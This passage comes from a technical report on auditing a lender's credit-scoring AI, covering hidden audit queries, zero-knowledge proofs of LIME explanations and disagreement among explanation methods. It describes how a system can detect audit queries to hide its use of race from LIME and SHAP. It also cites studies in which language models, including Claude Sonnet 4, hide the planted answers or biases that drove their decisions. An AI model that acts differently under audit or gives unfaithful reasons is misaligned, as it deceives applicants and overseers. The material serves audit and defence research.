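Since the company does not know which answers count, it has to make the whole candidate set look fair. The paper's main theorem says that a company can pass with probability at least 1 − δ if it alters

(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

answers. Here d is the true gap in the candidate set, ε is the largest gap the auditor accepts, and N_min and n_min are the sizes of the smaller group in the candidate set and in the sample. The square root is a safety margin, which the company needs because a random sample may look worse than the full set.

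Suppose the lender has a true gap of 30 points, the auditor accepts 20, and both groups are equally large. In an ordinary audit of 1,000 known queries, the lender could pass by altering 50 answers, or 5%. If the auditor hides those 1,000 queries among 10,000 candidates, the lender would have to alter 1,162 answers, or 11.6%, for a 95% chance of passing, according to the formula. With q = 1, the detection rate for 20 canaries rises from 64% to 92%.

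The theorem states how many alterations are enough for a near-certain pass, but the paper presents this as the number a deceptive company must make, which is a stronger claim. A lender that accepted roughly even odds of failing could alter about 5% of the answers, as in the ordinary audit, and the canaries would be no more likely to catch it. The protocol therefore makes the lender choose between a higher risk of failing and a higher risk of detection.

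Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues calculated detection rates for models trained on three real datasets, assuming a company wanted to hide half its gap. The table shows four of their seven comparisons, with 50 canaries and q = 0.8.

| Data and groups compared | True gap (percentage points) | Detection in an ordinary audit | Detection with hidden queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, gender | 2.8 | 20% | 36% |
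| Credit card defaults, education | 4.4 | 15% | 27% |
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, language | 0.8 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the queries roughly doubles the lower rates, but this result depends on the paper's assumption that the company would remove its whole gap, which takes about twice as many changes as removing half. The paper assumes this even though, by the published figures, removing the whole gap would not meet the theorem's condition, because the accepted gap was smaller than the safety margin in all seven comparisons. Small gaps are also hard to police. For gender in the credit card data, 99% detection would take about 510 canaries even with hidden queries.

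The cryptography takes little time or bandwidth. Retrieving one answer from a 128-kilobyte database, which could hold about a million yes-or-no answers, took 1.1 milliseconds and 8 kilobytes of traffic. Reading 1,000 answers would take about a second. The lender would have to score every candidate but could keep its model unchanged.

The guarantee assumes that the candidates represent the people the company serves and include enough members of each group. The company also knows that the whole set belongs to an audit, so it can still answer differently than it would for its customers. The auditing program avoids this problem with real applications because the lender must record each decision before it knows which ones the operator will examine. R²esPIR would be more useful for hypothetical cases, such as thousands of logged applications with the district changed.

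### Queries that look unlike real applications

Proving which model the lender used does not help if the deception is built into the model. The lender could commit to one model and use it for every case, and that model could still treat unusual applications differently. LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to this because they test the model on altered copies of an application, many of which are implausible, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed that a system can detect such copies and keep a feature like race out of its explanations while still using it to judge real people.

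An early defence, from Carmichael and Scheirer's *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023), compares the system's answer to each query with its answers to the most similar real cases. Suppose that among a query's nearest neighbours, the refused applicants are at a typical distance of 1 and the approved ones at 3. A refusal then scores 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, and an approval scores 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. A low score means the answer is out of line with how the system treats similar people. The auditor then checks whether answers to LIME's or SHAP's queries score lower overall than answers to real cases.

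Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on COMPAS, German Credit and a dataset of crime rates in US communities. With SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 for the difference in scores separated all the deceptive systems from the honest ones. With LIME, the threshold had to be between 0.11 and 0.12. At 0.10 the auditor would have accused an honest system, and at 0.15 would have missed two deceptive ones. An auditor who had to set the threshold in advance could easily get it wrong.

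The defence can also repair the explanations. It discards queries with suspicious answers, generates new ones until it has enough, and runs LIME or SHAP on the queries it kept. On the German Credit data, Carmichael and Scheirer measured how well LIME's ranking of features agreed with the features the system used. The correlation was 0.27 for an honest system, 0.18 for a deceptive one, and 0.27 with the defence. For SHAP the figures were 0.24, 0.12 and 0.27.

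Each biased system in these tests relied on one sensitive feature, and all the deceptive ones worked in the same way, so the results are weak evidence about subtler deception. Other researchers changed the explanation methods to generate more realistic queries. Later work on audits, including R²esPIR, has focused on hiding queries or checking answers against private data. But Carmichael and Scheirer's method suits the auditing program well because it needs a sample of real cases with the system's answers, which the log provides. In their tests on COMPAS, using only 10% of the available data hardly affected how well the method recognised abnormal answers.

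### Seeing inside the model

So far the auditor has seen only the model's answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much it helps to see the calculations behind them. In their main test of manipulation, a company receives a query but returns the model's response to a different input. For Anna, this would be like the company answering a test of her application with another applicant's result.

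Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small neural networks, each with five input features, on artificial data. For each query, they prepared an honest response and a false one. The false response was one the same network had produced for a similar input with the opposite decision. They then trained other neural networks, called probes, to tell the two responses apart. They trained the probes on about 1,050 of the networks and tested them on about 240 others, using new queries.

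At the lowest access level, the auditor saw only the network's decision. The next level added the raw score from which the network derives that decision. Further levels added the values in its three hidden layers, the intermediate stages of the calculation, starting with the layer closest to the output.

Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the probe does no better than guessing.

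With decisions alone, the probes scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. A decision such as "refused" doesn't reveal the input that produced it, so a probe could recognise a false one only by learning how that particular network decides. On average across query counts and probe sizes, the raw score added 0.08 and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added another 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and retains information that later layers lose.

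These gains bring the average to about 0.69. A probe at that level would still rank the honest response as more suspicious in almost a third of pairs, so it could help an operator choose which cases to investigate but could not prove that any one response was false. Results improved with more queries up to about 100 per network, then levelled off. Larger probes rarely did better than smaller ones, except the very smallest.

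The results in the same paper were different for measuring fairness. The probes estimated the gap between two groups' average decisions in 1,650 small networks, using 4 to 100 queries at a time. For all but the smaller probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The fairness gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs has little need to examine a network's internals.

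A lender could cite this result to refuse access for a fairness audit, but the same argument would not work against an audit that looks for deception. Whether the operator could legally insist on access is a separate matter. If the lender already has to prove that its committed model produced each score from the recorded input, it cannot substitute another applicant's result, so the operator does not need a probe to look for such substitutions.

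It is unclear how far the findings apply to real credit models. Each network in the manipulation test had only 865 adjustable parameters and took five random numbers as input, while a credit model may combine hundreds of related facts about a person. Goyal and colleagues also tested only one kind of manipulation, in which the internal values were genuine but belonged to another input. They did not test whether a company might fabricate those values too, though they expect that to be harder.

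A probe may also fail on kinds of deception it was not trained on. In a third experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies by large language models. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. A more basic obstacle is that many lenders use gradient-boosted trees, which have no hidden layers to inspect.

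## Proving that an explanation was computed as declared

Once the auditing program has identified the model that produced Anna's refusal, it can check whether the explanation on her record came from that model. Suppose the lender declares that it explains every refusal with LIME and reports the inputs with the largest coefficients. A program with access to the model can run LIME itself and compare the result with Anna's recorded explanation. If the lender keeps the model secret, the lender has to prove that it ran LIME correctly, which is now possible for small models.

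### Recomputing the explanation

For a counterfactual, recomputation takes only one extra run of the model, with the figure that the letter names. LIME and SHAP involve more choices, so the lender and the operator have to fix four things before the first decision:

- the algorithm, including the software version, because two versions of LIME may alter applications in different ways.
- the settings. For LIME these include the number of altered copies, how far they may differ from the real application, how quickly their weight falls with distance, and how many inputs the explanation lists.
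- the reference data. With the typical applicant as the reference, SHAP gives Anna's debt 9 points, her job 5 and her district 6. If the operator's reference applicant had also held her job for only 12 months, the shares would be 10, 0 and 6, and the program would accuse an honest lender.
- the random seed. Different seeds would leave a random error that shrinks only with the square root of the number of copies, so it takes 30,000 copies instead of 300 to reduce it to a tenth.

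The operator should issue the seed, because a lender that chose its own seed could try several and keep the explanation it liked best. When all four are fixed, any difference larger than a rounding error means the recorded explanation did not come from the declared procedure.

This takes little computation for a credit model. With 300 altered copies per application, 10,000 explanations a month require 3 million runs of the model. If the model scores 10,000 applications in five seconds, the runs take 25 minutes, and fitting the formulas adds little time. The difficulty is that the operator needs a copy of the model.

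### Proving an explanation of a secret model

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, present a system for a bank that will not show its model to customers. The bank sends each customer a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it computed both correctly. The system has to meet five requirements:

1. The bank uses the same model for every customer.
2. It computes the explanation correctly, by the declared method.
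3. The model it explains is the one that made the decision.
4. The model's weights stay confidential.
5. The proofs are reliable, so an honest bank can always produce one that passes, and a dishonest bank has practically no chance of passing with a false one.

Only the weights are secret. Customers know the settings of the explanation method and the model's architecture, such as the number of layers in a neural network.

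LIME's task is to find the simple formula that best imitates the model around one application. In the version that ExpProof uses, the best formula is the one with the lowest value of

(1/2n) Σ πᵢ (yᵢ − b − w·zᵢ)² + α Σ |wⱼ|.

The first sum runs over the n altered copies of the application. zᵢ is the i-th copy, yᵢ is the model's output for it, and b + w·zᵢ is the formula's prediction, where w is the list of coefficients and b is a constant. The squared difference measures how poorly the formula approximates the model on that copy. The copy's weight, πᵢ, can be smaller for copies further from the real application.

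The second sum adds up the sizes of the coefficients, which adds a penalty for each input the formula uses. A larger α pushes more coefficients to zero, which keeps the explanation short. Statisticians call this kind of fitting the lasso. The inputs with the largest remaining coefficients become the explanation.

### One application through the protocol

For Anna's lender, the protocol would work as follows.

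1. Before the first decision, the lender publishes a commitment to the model's weights and another to a secret random number.
2. When Anna applies, she or the operator sends the lender a second random number.
3. The lender adds the two numbers together. It feeds the sum into a hash function called Poseidon, which is cheap to use inside a zero-knowledge proof, and uses the results to make the altered copies.
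4. The lender runs the model on Anna's application and on every copy, and fits the formula.
5. It produces one proof that covers the copies, all the model's outputs, the quality of the fit and the choice of the largest coefficients.
6. Anna or the operator checks the proof against the published commitments.

Neither side controls the altered copies, because the lender fixed its number before it saw Anna's, and Anna chose hers without knowing the lender's. Few applicants would supply a random number, and if the lender supplied it for them, this protection would be lost. The auditing program could instead issue one number per application, so that the lender could not ask for another when it disliked the result.

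The lender proves the model's output for each copy with the same kind of proof that shows which model scored Anna. ExpProof uses an existing software library, ezkl, for this part. The weights πᵢ involve an exponential function, whose values the lender proves using an agreed table.

### Checking the fit by its duality gap

Finding the best formula takes many small adjustments, and proving each one would be slow. ExpProof therefore lets the lender find the formula by any method and checks only that the result is close to the best possible.

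An example with one altered copy and one coefficient shows how. Take z = 1, y = 3, π = 1, α = 1 and b = 0. The objective is then

½(3 − w)² + |w|.

Suppose the lender claims that w = 1.98 is as good as the best answer. Putting 1.98 into the objective gives 2.5002. To show that no other value of w does much better, the lender supplies a second number, u, which must lie between −1 and 1. For any such u, the objective can never fall below

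3u − ½u².

The floor follows from adding two inequalities. The first is ½(3 − w)² ≥ u(3 − w) − ½u², which holds because the difference between its two sides is half a square. The second is |w| ≥ uw.

With u = 1 the floor is 2.5. The duality gap is the distance between the lender's value and the floor, here 0.0002, and the best possible value must lie within it. The operator only has to put two numbers into two formulas. The lender can find u by any method, because a badly chosen u lowers the floor and makes the lender's own answer look worse.

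Which answers pass depends on how large a gap the check accepts. Yadav and colleagues used a limit of 0.001 in their experiments. In this example, where the exact answer is w = 2, that limit accepts anything from about 1.96 to 2.04. With a limit of 2, the lender could claim that w was zero and that the input had no influence. Yadav and colleagues therefore make the limit public and say that the customer or a regulator should ideally set it.

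A small gap also guarantees a good fit more directly than it guarantees correct coefficients. If two inputs rose and fell together in nearly all the altered copies, quite different coefficients would fit almost equally well. The paper's error bound for the coefficients therefore grows when the copies vary little in some direction. LIME's copies should mostly avoid this problem because the software alters each input independently. The bound also grows with the square root of the gap, so making the coefficients ten times as precise requires a limit on the gap that is a hundred times smaller.

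### How faithful the explanations were

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three public datasets: Adult (14 input features), German Credit (20) and a set of credit card defaults (23). On each dataset, they trained both a neural network with two layers of 16 units and a random forest, a model that combines the answers of several decision trees (five or six here). Converting the networks' weights to four decimal places, so that the proof system could handle them, lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

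They compared four variants of LIME. Two drew the altered copies evenly from a small box around the application, and two drew them from a normal distribution centred on it. In each pair, one variant gave more weight to copies closer to the application, and the other weighted all copies equally. If monthly debt payments in the lender's data had a standard deviation of €300, copies of Anna's application drawn from the box would have payments between €640 and €760.

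To measure fidelity, the researchers generated 1,000 new points close to each application and counted how often the explanation and the model gave the same decision. With 300 copies per explanation, the four variants differed by less than the measurement uncertainty. Normal sampling did slightly better on the credit card data, which has the most features. Increasing the copies to 5,000 raised fidelity in every case.

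The decision on an applicant far from the pass mark is harder to explain if LIME works with decisions instead of scores. The lender would refuse nearly all the altered copies of her application, and a formula fitted to identical answers can't show what affected the decision. BorderLIME, a variant of LIME, first searches in several random directions for a similar case with the opposite decision, then runs LIME around the nearest one it finds. Its explanations were at least as faithful as standard LIME's, and sometimes more faithful. But they depended more on how the software drew the copies, and on two of the datasets uniform sampling needed three times as many copies to match normal sampling.

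These figures measure how well LIME imitates the model. The proof does not improve them, and an explanation with poor fidelity still gets a valid proof if the lender followed the procedure.

### What the proofs cost

The experiments ran on a server with 64 processors and no GPU, with 300 copies per explanation. For neural networks and standard LIME, every variant took at most about 1.5 minutes to prove and 0.12 seconds to verify, and a proof took up at most 13 kilobytes. The table gives averages for the variant with normal sampling and equal weights, which Yadav and colleagues consider the most practical. The last column is the proving time multiplied by the lender's 10,000 monthly decisions.

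| Model | Method | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size | Proving time for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Standard LIME | 1.17 min | 0.11 s | 10.4 KB | 195 hours |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.85 min | 0.30 s | 18.3 KB | 808 hours |
| Random forest | Standard LIME | 2.02 min | 0.14 s | 16.2 KB | 337 hours |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.46 min | 0.44 s | 17.3 KB | 1,410 hours |

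If each proof took the maximum of 1.5 minutes, the lender would need one such server for 250 hours a month, or a little over ten days. At $3 an hour, that would cost $750, or 7.5 cents per decision. The real cost would be lower because only refused applicants receive a reason. The operator could check all the proofs in 20 minutes. BorderLIME for a random forest would need two servers running all month.

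The number of features hardly affected these computing requirements, but model size did. Yadav and colleagues timed the parts of the proof separately for neural networks with 2 to 40 layers of 16 units.

| Layers | Altered copies | Fit of the formula | Model's outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 s | 60 s | 42 s | 125 s |
| 10 | 24 s | 60 s | 108 s | 193 s |
| 20 | 25 s | 61 s | 179 s | 264 s |
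| 40 | 26 s | 62 s | 319 s | 407 s |

The total for two layers is higher than the 1.5-minute maximum for a complete proof, probably because separate proofs repeat some of the work. Even so, the first two parts take almost the same time for every model, while proving the outputs grows from a third of the total time to more than three quarters. Speeding up proofs of a model's outputs therefore also speeds up proofs of its explanations.

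The tested models are much smaller than many used in practice. Proving an explanation for a lender's model that combines hundreds of trees would take more computation than the table shows, but the tests did not measure how much more.

### Recomputation, trusted hardware or proof

Trusted hardware is a compromise between handing the operator the model and proving every explanation. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) propose "inference cards" in *Laminator*. These are signed statements from a TEE that tie an output to its model and input, much like Bicakci's bundles. They note that a card could also tie an explanation to the same run. None of the four kinds of statement they tested covers explanations, but adding one would be fairly easy because it needs only a new program in the TEE and someone to certify it.

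For the lender, that program would be LIME with the agreed settings. The operator would approve its hash, and the lender could keep the model on its own side. The three options compare as follows for 10,000 explanations a month.

| | Operator recomputes | Attested TEE | ExpProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | About 25 minutes | Slightly more | Up to 250 hours, plus 20 minutes to verify |
| Who sees the weights | Lender and operator | Lender | Lender |
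| Whom Anna must trust | The operator | The chip maker and whoever approves the software | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof |

Anna would still depend on a trusted third party in several ways, even though ExpProof seems to remove the need for one. She would probably need someone else's software to check the proof. She also has to know that the lender gave her the same commitment as everyone else. If the lender sent a different commitment to applicants from her district, every proof would still be valid, but the first of the five requirements would fail. A public log of commitments solves this only if somebody monitors it.

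The proof covers a list of coefficients, not the letter that Anna receives. The letter could mention only her debts even if the list puts her district near the top, so someone has to compare the two. The auditing program could do this for every letter using the proven explanation, without access to the model.

None of the three options keeps the model completely secret once the lender releases explanations. Yadav and colleagues guarantee that the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the decision and the explanation reveal, but anyone who collected thousands of explanations could learn a good deal about how the lender weighs debts against time in a job.

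For a lender with an ordinary credit model, recomputation inside an attested TEE is probably the best choice. It adds almost no overhead, and the operator never handles the weights. Proofs make more sense when the parties distrust the hardware, perhaps because the lender owns it. The lender could then prove only a random sample of explanations, as it could for scores. Proving 300 explanations would take at most seven and a half hours of computing.

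### Counterfactuals, SHAP and larger models

Yadav and colleagues believed their system was the first to prove that explanations of a confidential model were computed as declared. As of late 2026, no equivalent seems to exist for SHAP or counterfactuals, although parts of one do.

Proving a counterfactual explanation hardly requires a new system. To prove that payments of €580 would have got Anna the loan, the lender proves two outputs of its committed model, one for €700 and one for €580. This takes a small fraction of the computation needed for a LIME proof, which covers 301 outputs. Proving that lowering the payments to €580 is the smallest change that would have worked is much harder, because the lender has to rule out every smaller one. In *Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations for Federated AI*, Berning, Dunning and colleagues (2026) address the related problem of producing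 counterfactuals without exposing private data when several organisations train a model together.

SHAP needs more outputs. With three inputs, Anna's shares depend on the outputs for eight versions of her application, one for each way of mixing her figures with the typical applicant's. With 20 inputs, there are more than a million versions. The lender would have to prove the outputs for a random sample of them, drawn with numbers that neither side controls, or use a shortcut that suits its kind of model.

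*ZK-Value* (2026) shows how such a shortcut can save the prover work. It proves Shapley scores for a different purpose, valuing each record in a dataset for a buyer. It groups similar records so that an exact formula can calculate each score from the number of records in the groups. The prover commits to these counts and does not have to prove a calculation for every pair of records. Fast exact formulas also exist for the SHAP values of tree models, so a similar approach might work for credit scoring.

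The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a more general framework. The company commits to its training data and model, and proves that the model was trained on that data. An auditor can later request any function of the data and model, and the company returns the result with a proof. In principle this could include SHAP values, but the computation needed would depend on how many model outputs each request required.

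Proving that a large language model's output was computed as declared is still difficult. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applied its proofs to DeepSeek-V3, one of the largest open models of its time, but the proofs were still slow on ordinary processors. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) reported that none of the four vendors it examined sold zero-knowledge proofs of a model's outputs, and judged the cost for the largest models to be orders of magnitude too high for commercial use.

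FlashProve, released two months later, sharply reduced the computing needed for proofs, but LIME multiplies it again. The lender would need 26 GPU hours a month to prove one output per application, but about 7,800 to prove the outputs for 300 altered copies of each. That would keep 11 H100 GPUs busy all month, and checking the proofs would take another 14,000 hours of computing. Covering only a random sample of 300 applications would take about 234 GPU hours, which a large lender could afford.

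None of these proofs covers how the committed model was trained. Yadav and colleagues point out that a company could have trained the model to produce innocent-looking explanations alongside biased decisions, and that ruling this out requires a proof of training. For gradient-boosted trees, the training proof in *ZKBoost* would show that the lender had followed the standard training procedure on the data it committed to, without adding a hidden goal for the explanations.

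## Why a correctly computed explanation can still mislead

The lender can prove that it applied its declared method to its committed model and still give Anna a reason that another sound method would rank last. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that better software cannot solve this problem, because a complex model generally has no single true reason for a decision. One method can measure how steeply the score changes near an application, another can measure how the applicant differs from other people, and nothing in the model makes either measure the correct one.

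The freedom to choose among explanations does little harm when developers debug their own model, since they want the most useful one. But a lender that expects a complaint has a motive to choose the explanation that is hardest to contest.

### Three honest reasons for one refusal

Anna would have got the loan if any one of three inputs had been different, with typical debts, a typical time in her job or an average district. But none of these inputs was enough on its own to cause the refusal. For example, an applicant with Anna's debts who was typical in every other way would score 60, above the pass mark of 54. Someone with the lender's complete formula could calculate all this and still have no basis for calling one input the real reason.

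Three common methods each put a different input first, because they answer different questions.

| Method | Question | Result for Anna | Top reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | How much of the 20-point gap does each input account for? | Debts 9, district 6, job 5 | Debts |
| LIME | How fast does the score change near her application? | District 6, debts 5 per €100, job 2 per year | District |
| Smallest single change | Which figure has to move least, given how much applicants vary? | Job 0.3 standard deviations, debts 0.4 | Time in job |

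The last row assumes standard deviations of 120 months for time in the job and €300 for debt payments. It also assumes that an average district would be a bigger change than either. A letter based on any of these methods would be accurate, but if each letter gave only one reason, only the one based on LIME would mention the district.

### Method, settings, model and reference data

Bordt and colleagues show that explanation methods also disagree on real data. They trained gradient-boosted trees to predict from 12 personal characteristics whether someone earned more than $50,000, then explained one person's result with LIME, two versions of SHAP and a counterfactual method called DiCE. The four explanations differed markedly. Age had a large influence in one of the SHAP explanations, while capital gains ranked first in the DiCE explanation.

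Explanation methods also disagree about credit models. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared how SHAP and LIME ranked the inputs to a credit-risk model by overall importance. Their top-ten lists shared eight inputs but ordered them differently. LIME's top input, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

One method can also give many explanations for the same decision. On the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Explanations can also depend on settings such as the unit of measurement. Measuring Anna's debts in units of €200 instead of €100 would double their LIME coefficient to 10 and rank them above the district.

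Even with the method and settings fixed, the explanation depends on the exact model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP could explain a shared prediction quite differently for each. Bordt and colleagues also used gradient-boosted trees with 76% accuracy to generate counterfactuals for a typical German Credit applicant. Fewer than half of them worked for a logistic regression that was 74% accurate and had made the same decision. Anna's advice could therefore stop working when the lender replaced its model, even if the new model was no better and also refused her.

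The last choice is the reference data. In an artificial example with two population groups, Bordt and colleagues changed SHAP's reference from one group to everyone, and almost all the influence moved from one input to the other. Anna's district could disappear from her explanation in the same way. An otherwise typical applicant from her own district would score 62. Compared with that person, Anna loses 9 points for her debts, 5 for her job and none for her district.

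### What an auditing program can do

The lender and the operator already have to fix the method, settings and reference data in advance so that the program can check the explanations. If an independent body makes these choices instead, the lender can't pick the options that suit it. The chosen method still wouldn't be the only correct one, so the body needs to justify its choice.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that three established tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the auditing software cannot simply pick the method that scores best. One of the tests, comprehensiveness, removes the stated reasons and measures how much the model's support for its decision falls. Another, sufficiency, keeps only the stated reasons and checks whether that support remains. (Zhou and Joachims used "sufficiency"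 for a different measure.) If "removing" an input means replacing it with the typical value, Anna's debts score well on comprehensiveness, because she would have got the loan without them, but badly on sufficiency, because her debts alone would not have led to a refusal.

The paper argues that an explanation's purpose and legal setting should guide the choice. Its example is the notice in which American lenders must list the principal reasons for a refusal. One US bank has proposed choosing the reasons with the largest average contribution under a form of SHAP. The paper finds that the setting supports some of the choices in this procedure, but that the procedure's mathematical properties leave others unjustified. For a letter meant to help Anna get a loan next time, comprehensiveness seems the better test because it shows what would have changed the result.

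A program can also run several explanation methods and report where they disagree. If they do, the first reason in Anna's letter may not fully explain the decision. Disagreement doesn't show that the lender was dishonest, since the methods also differ when used honestly.

The most useful check is to change a stated reason and rerun the model, because the result doesn't depend on which explanation method the lender prefers. With 20 inputs, replacing each one and each pair with typical values would take 210 runs per application. For all 10,000 applications, that is 2.1 million runs, or about 18 minutes at 2,000 runs a second. If letters had to disclose every input that could have reversed the decision, this check would catch a lender that told the truth about Anna's debts to hide the role of the district.

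### Advice that stops working

A counterfactual explanation can be correct and still mislead someone who acts on it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old whose bank tells her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save for two years and assumes that being 34 by then won't matter, but if the bank uses a complex model, her age might change the decision.

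One proposal is an "explanation card" that states where the advice holds. In an example using a decision tree trained on German credit data, the card advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and build up 100 Deutsche Marks. According to the card, any larger amount would also work, provided that she does not open a checking account. The card also states that her housing makes no difference, but that a new job or another dependant might change the result.

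The auditing program could check such a card by running the model on inputs across the range the card describes. This is easy with a decision tree, because each of its final branches gives one answer for a whole region of inputs. For a model with hundreds of inputs, the program could test only a sample of the range, unless the model's structure allowed a proof covering all of it. The program could also recheck earlier advice whenever the lender introduced a new model, and tell Anna if €580 was no longer low enough.

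### Does an auditor need explanations?

Bordt and colleagues argue that once an examiner can query the model, the lender's explanations become redundant. She has to run her own cases even to check whether the explanations have anything to do with the model, and if she can do that, she could test directly for discrimination with data and measures she chose. Full access to the code and training data wouldn't make the explanations more useful, because she would still have no correct explanation to compare them with.

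In the COMPAS study, plausible reasons were available for either decision for about two thirds of defendants, which also suggests that stated reasons are poor evidence about a system. Bordt and colleagues claim that queries are better evidence than explanations chosen by the party under investigation, but not that queries can settle every legal question.

Explanations can nevertheless reduce the number of queries an audit needs. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, studied how many it takes to find out whether a model uses a particular input, such as sex. For a linear model, one query is enough if the lender returns the closest counterfactual, which is the most similar set of inputs that gets the opposite decision. The counterfactual changes every input that has any weight, so if sex stays the same, the model doesn't use it.

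They also tested decision trees trained on credit card data. An auditor who saw the path each case took through the tree needed 17 to 54 queries on average to discover that the tree used sex as an input, while random testing needed 176 to 905.

These savings depend on honest explanations. The number of cases needed to check a rule-like explanation to within a margin Δ grows with 1/Δ², while the number needed to test the model directly grows with 1/Δ. At a margin of 1%, that is 10,000 cases versus 100, ignoring constants. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise auditors who suspect lying to ignore the explanations. Proof that the explanations were computed correctly would restore much of the savings, but an operator who can run an ordinary credit model thousands of times a second has little need to save a few hundred queries.

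A stronger reply is that Anna needs a reason for her own case, which a test of the whole system does not give her. A fairness audit might find that the lender refuses too many people from her district without showing whether lower debts would get her the loan. The lender might also pass such an audit and still send her a letter that gives a false reason.

The reason for a decision can also reveal grounds for challenging it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes an applicant in the German Credit data whom the model refused but would have accepted had they asked to borrow 38 marks more. LIME also showed that a larger request counted in the applicant's favour. A bank would struggle to defend this behaviour, and an average approval rate would probably not reveal it.

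This second reply justifies giving people explanations, but it doesn't justify letting the lender choose which explanation to give. The auditing program could calculate the counterfactuals and send them to Anna itself. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods, but they say the important question is who designs them. Their objection is therefore convincing as advice to auditors, but not as a case against explanations. The operator should judge the lender's system by direct tests and check the letters separately, because applicants act on them.

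### When a language model gives the reasons

A lender could instead ask a language model to read each application, decide and write the letter. The reasons would be fluent prose with no formula behind them. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a simple test for such reasons. The tester changes one factor in the input, then checks whether the decision changed and whether the new explanation mentions that factor. The explanation counts as faithful if both happen or neither does.

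Some experiments apply this test by planting an answer in the question. Models usually adopt the planted answer and then justify it as if they had worked it out. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran a test much closer to the lender's case. They gave seven language models, most of them from 2025, 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Another language model read 30 of the applications and suggested characteristics that might affect the decisions. It then wrote two versions of each application, which were meant to differ only in one such characteristic. A characteristic counted as a hidden influence if it met two conditions:

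- it shifted approvals in one direction by more than chance would explain
- the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than those with a majority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed with religion. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, one reply called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern and the other said that good creditworthiness outweighed them. Each reply would look reasonable to an applicant who saw only that one. Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, mostly without citing gender.

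To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply known biases. The method found 34 of the 40 biases that the model's output did not disclose, and correctly set aside all 40 that the output disclosed. The method can find only characteristics that someone thinks to test, and a hidden influence is not always improper.

Other results are more favourable. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, with five other language models as observers. Their measure is

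(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score would be 0.09/0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. Actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. But in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. At that rate, about 500 to 1,500 of 10,000 letters would be seriously misleading. In the income data, these failures were no more common when sex or race changed, but were more common when education did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from difficulty describing complicated reasoning, not from an attempt to hide social bias.

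Language models are less reliable when they advise people what to change. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models by having them predict from people's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000, and then say what change would have reversed the prediction. Without further instructions, the suggested changes worked 97% of the time but were usually much larger than necessary. When the models were asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate fell to 36%. Such a model might tell Anna to pay off all her debts when a smaller change would be enough, or tell her that €650 a month would be enough when it would still refuse her.

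Larger models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. The models edited each text to try to reverse their own decision, and the share of edits that succeeded rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Asking a model to identify the key evidence before editing brought its edits closer to what human readers considered relevant, but made them less faithful to the model. The program should therefore record the lender's full instructions to the model, since a prompt can make reasons more convincing without making them more accurate.

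### What the program can verify in prose

The program can test each claim in a letter by experiment. If the letter cites Anna's debts, the program lowers them and gets a new decision from the model in a separate conversation, so that the old answer can't influence the new one. It can also change her district, which the letter may not mention.

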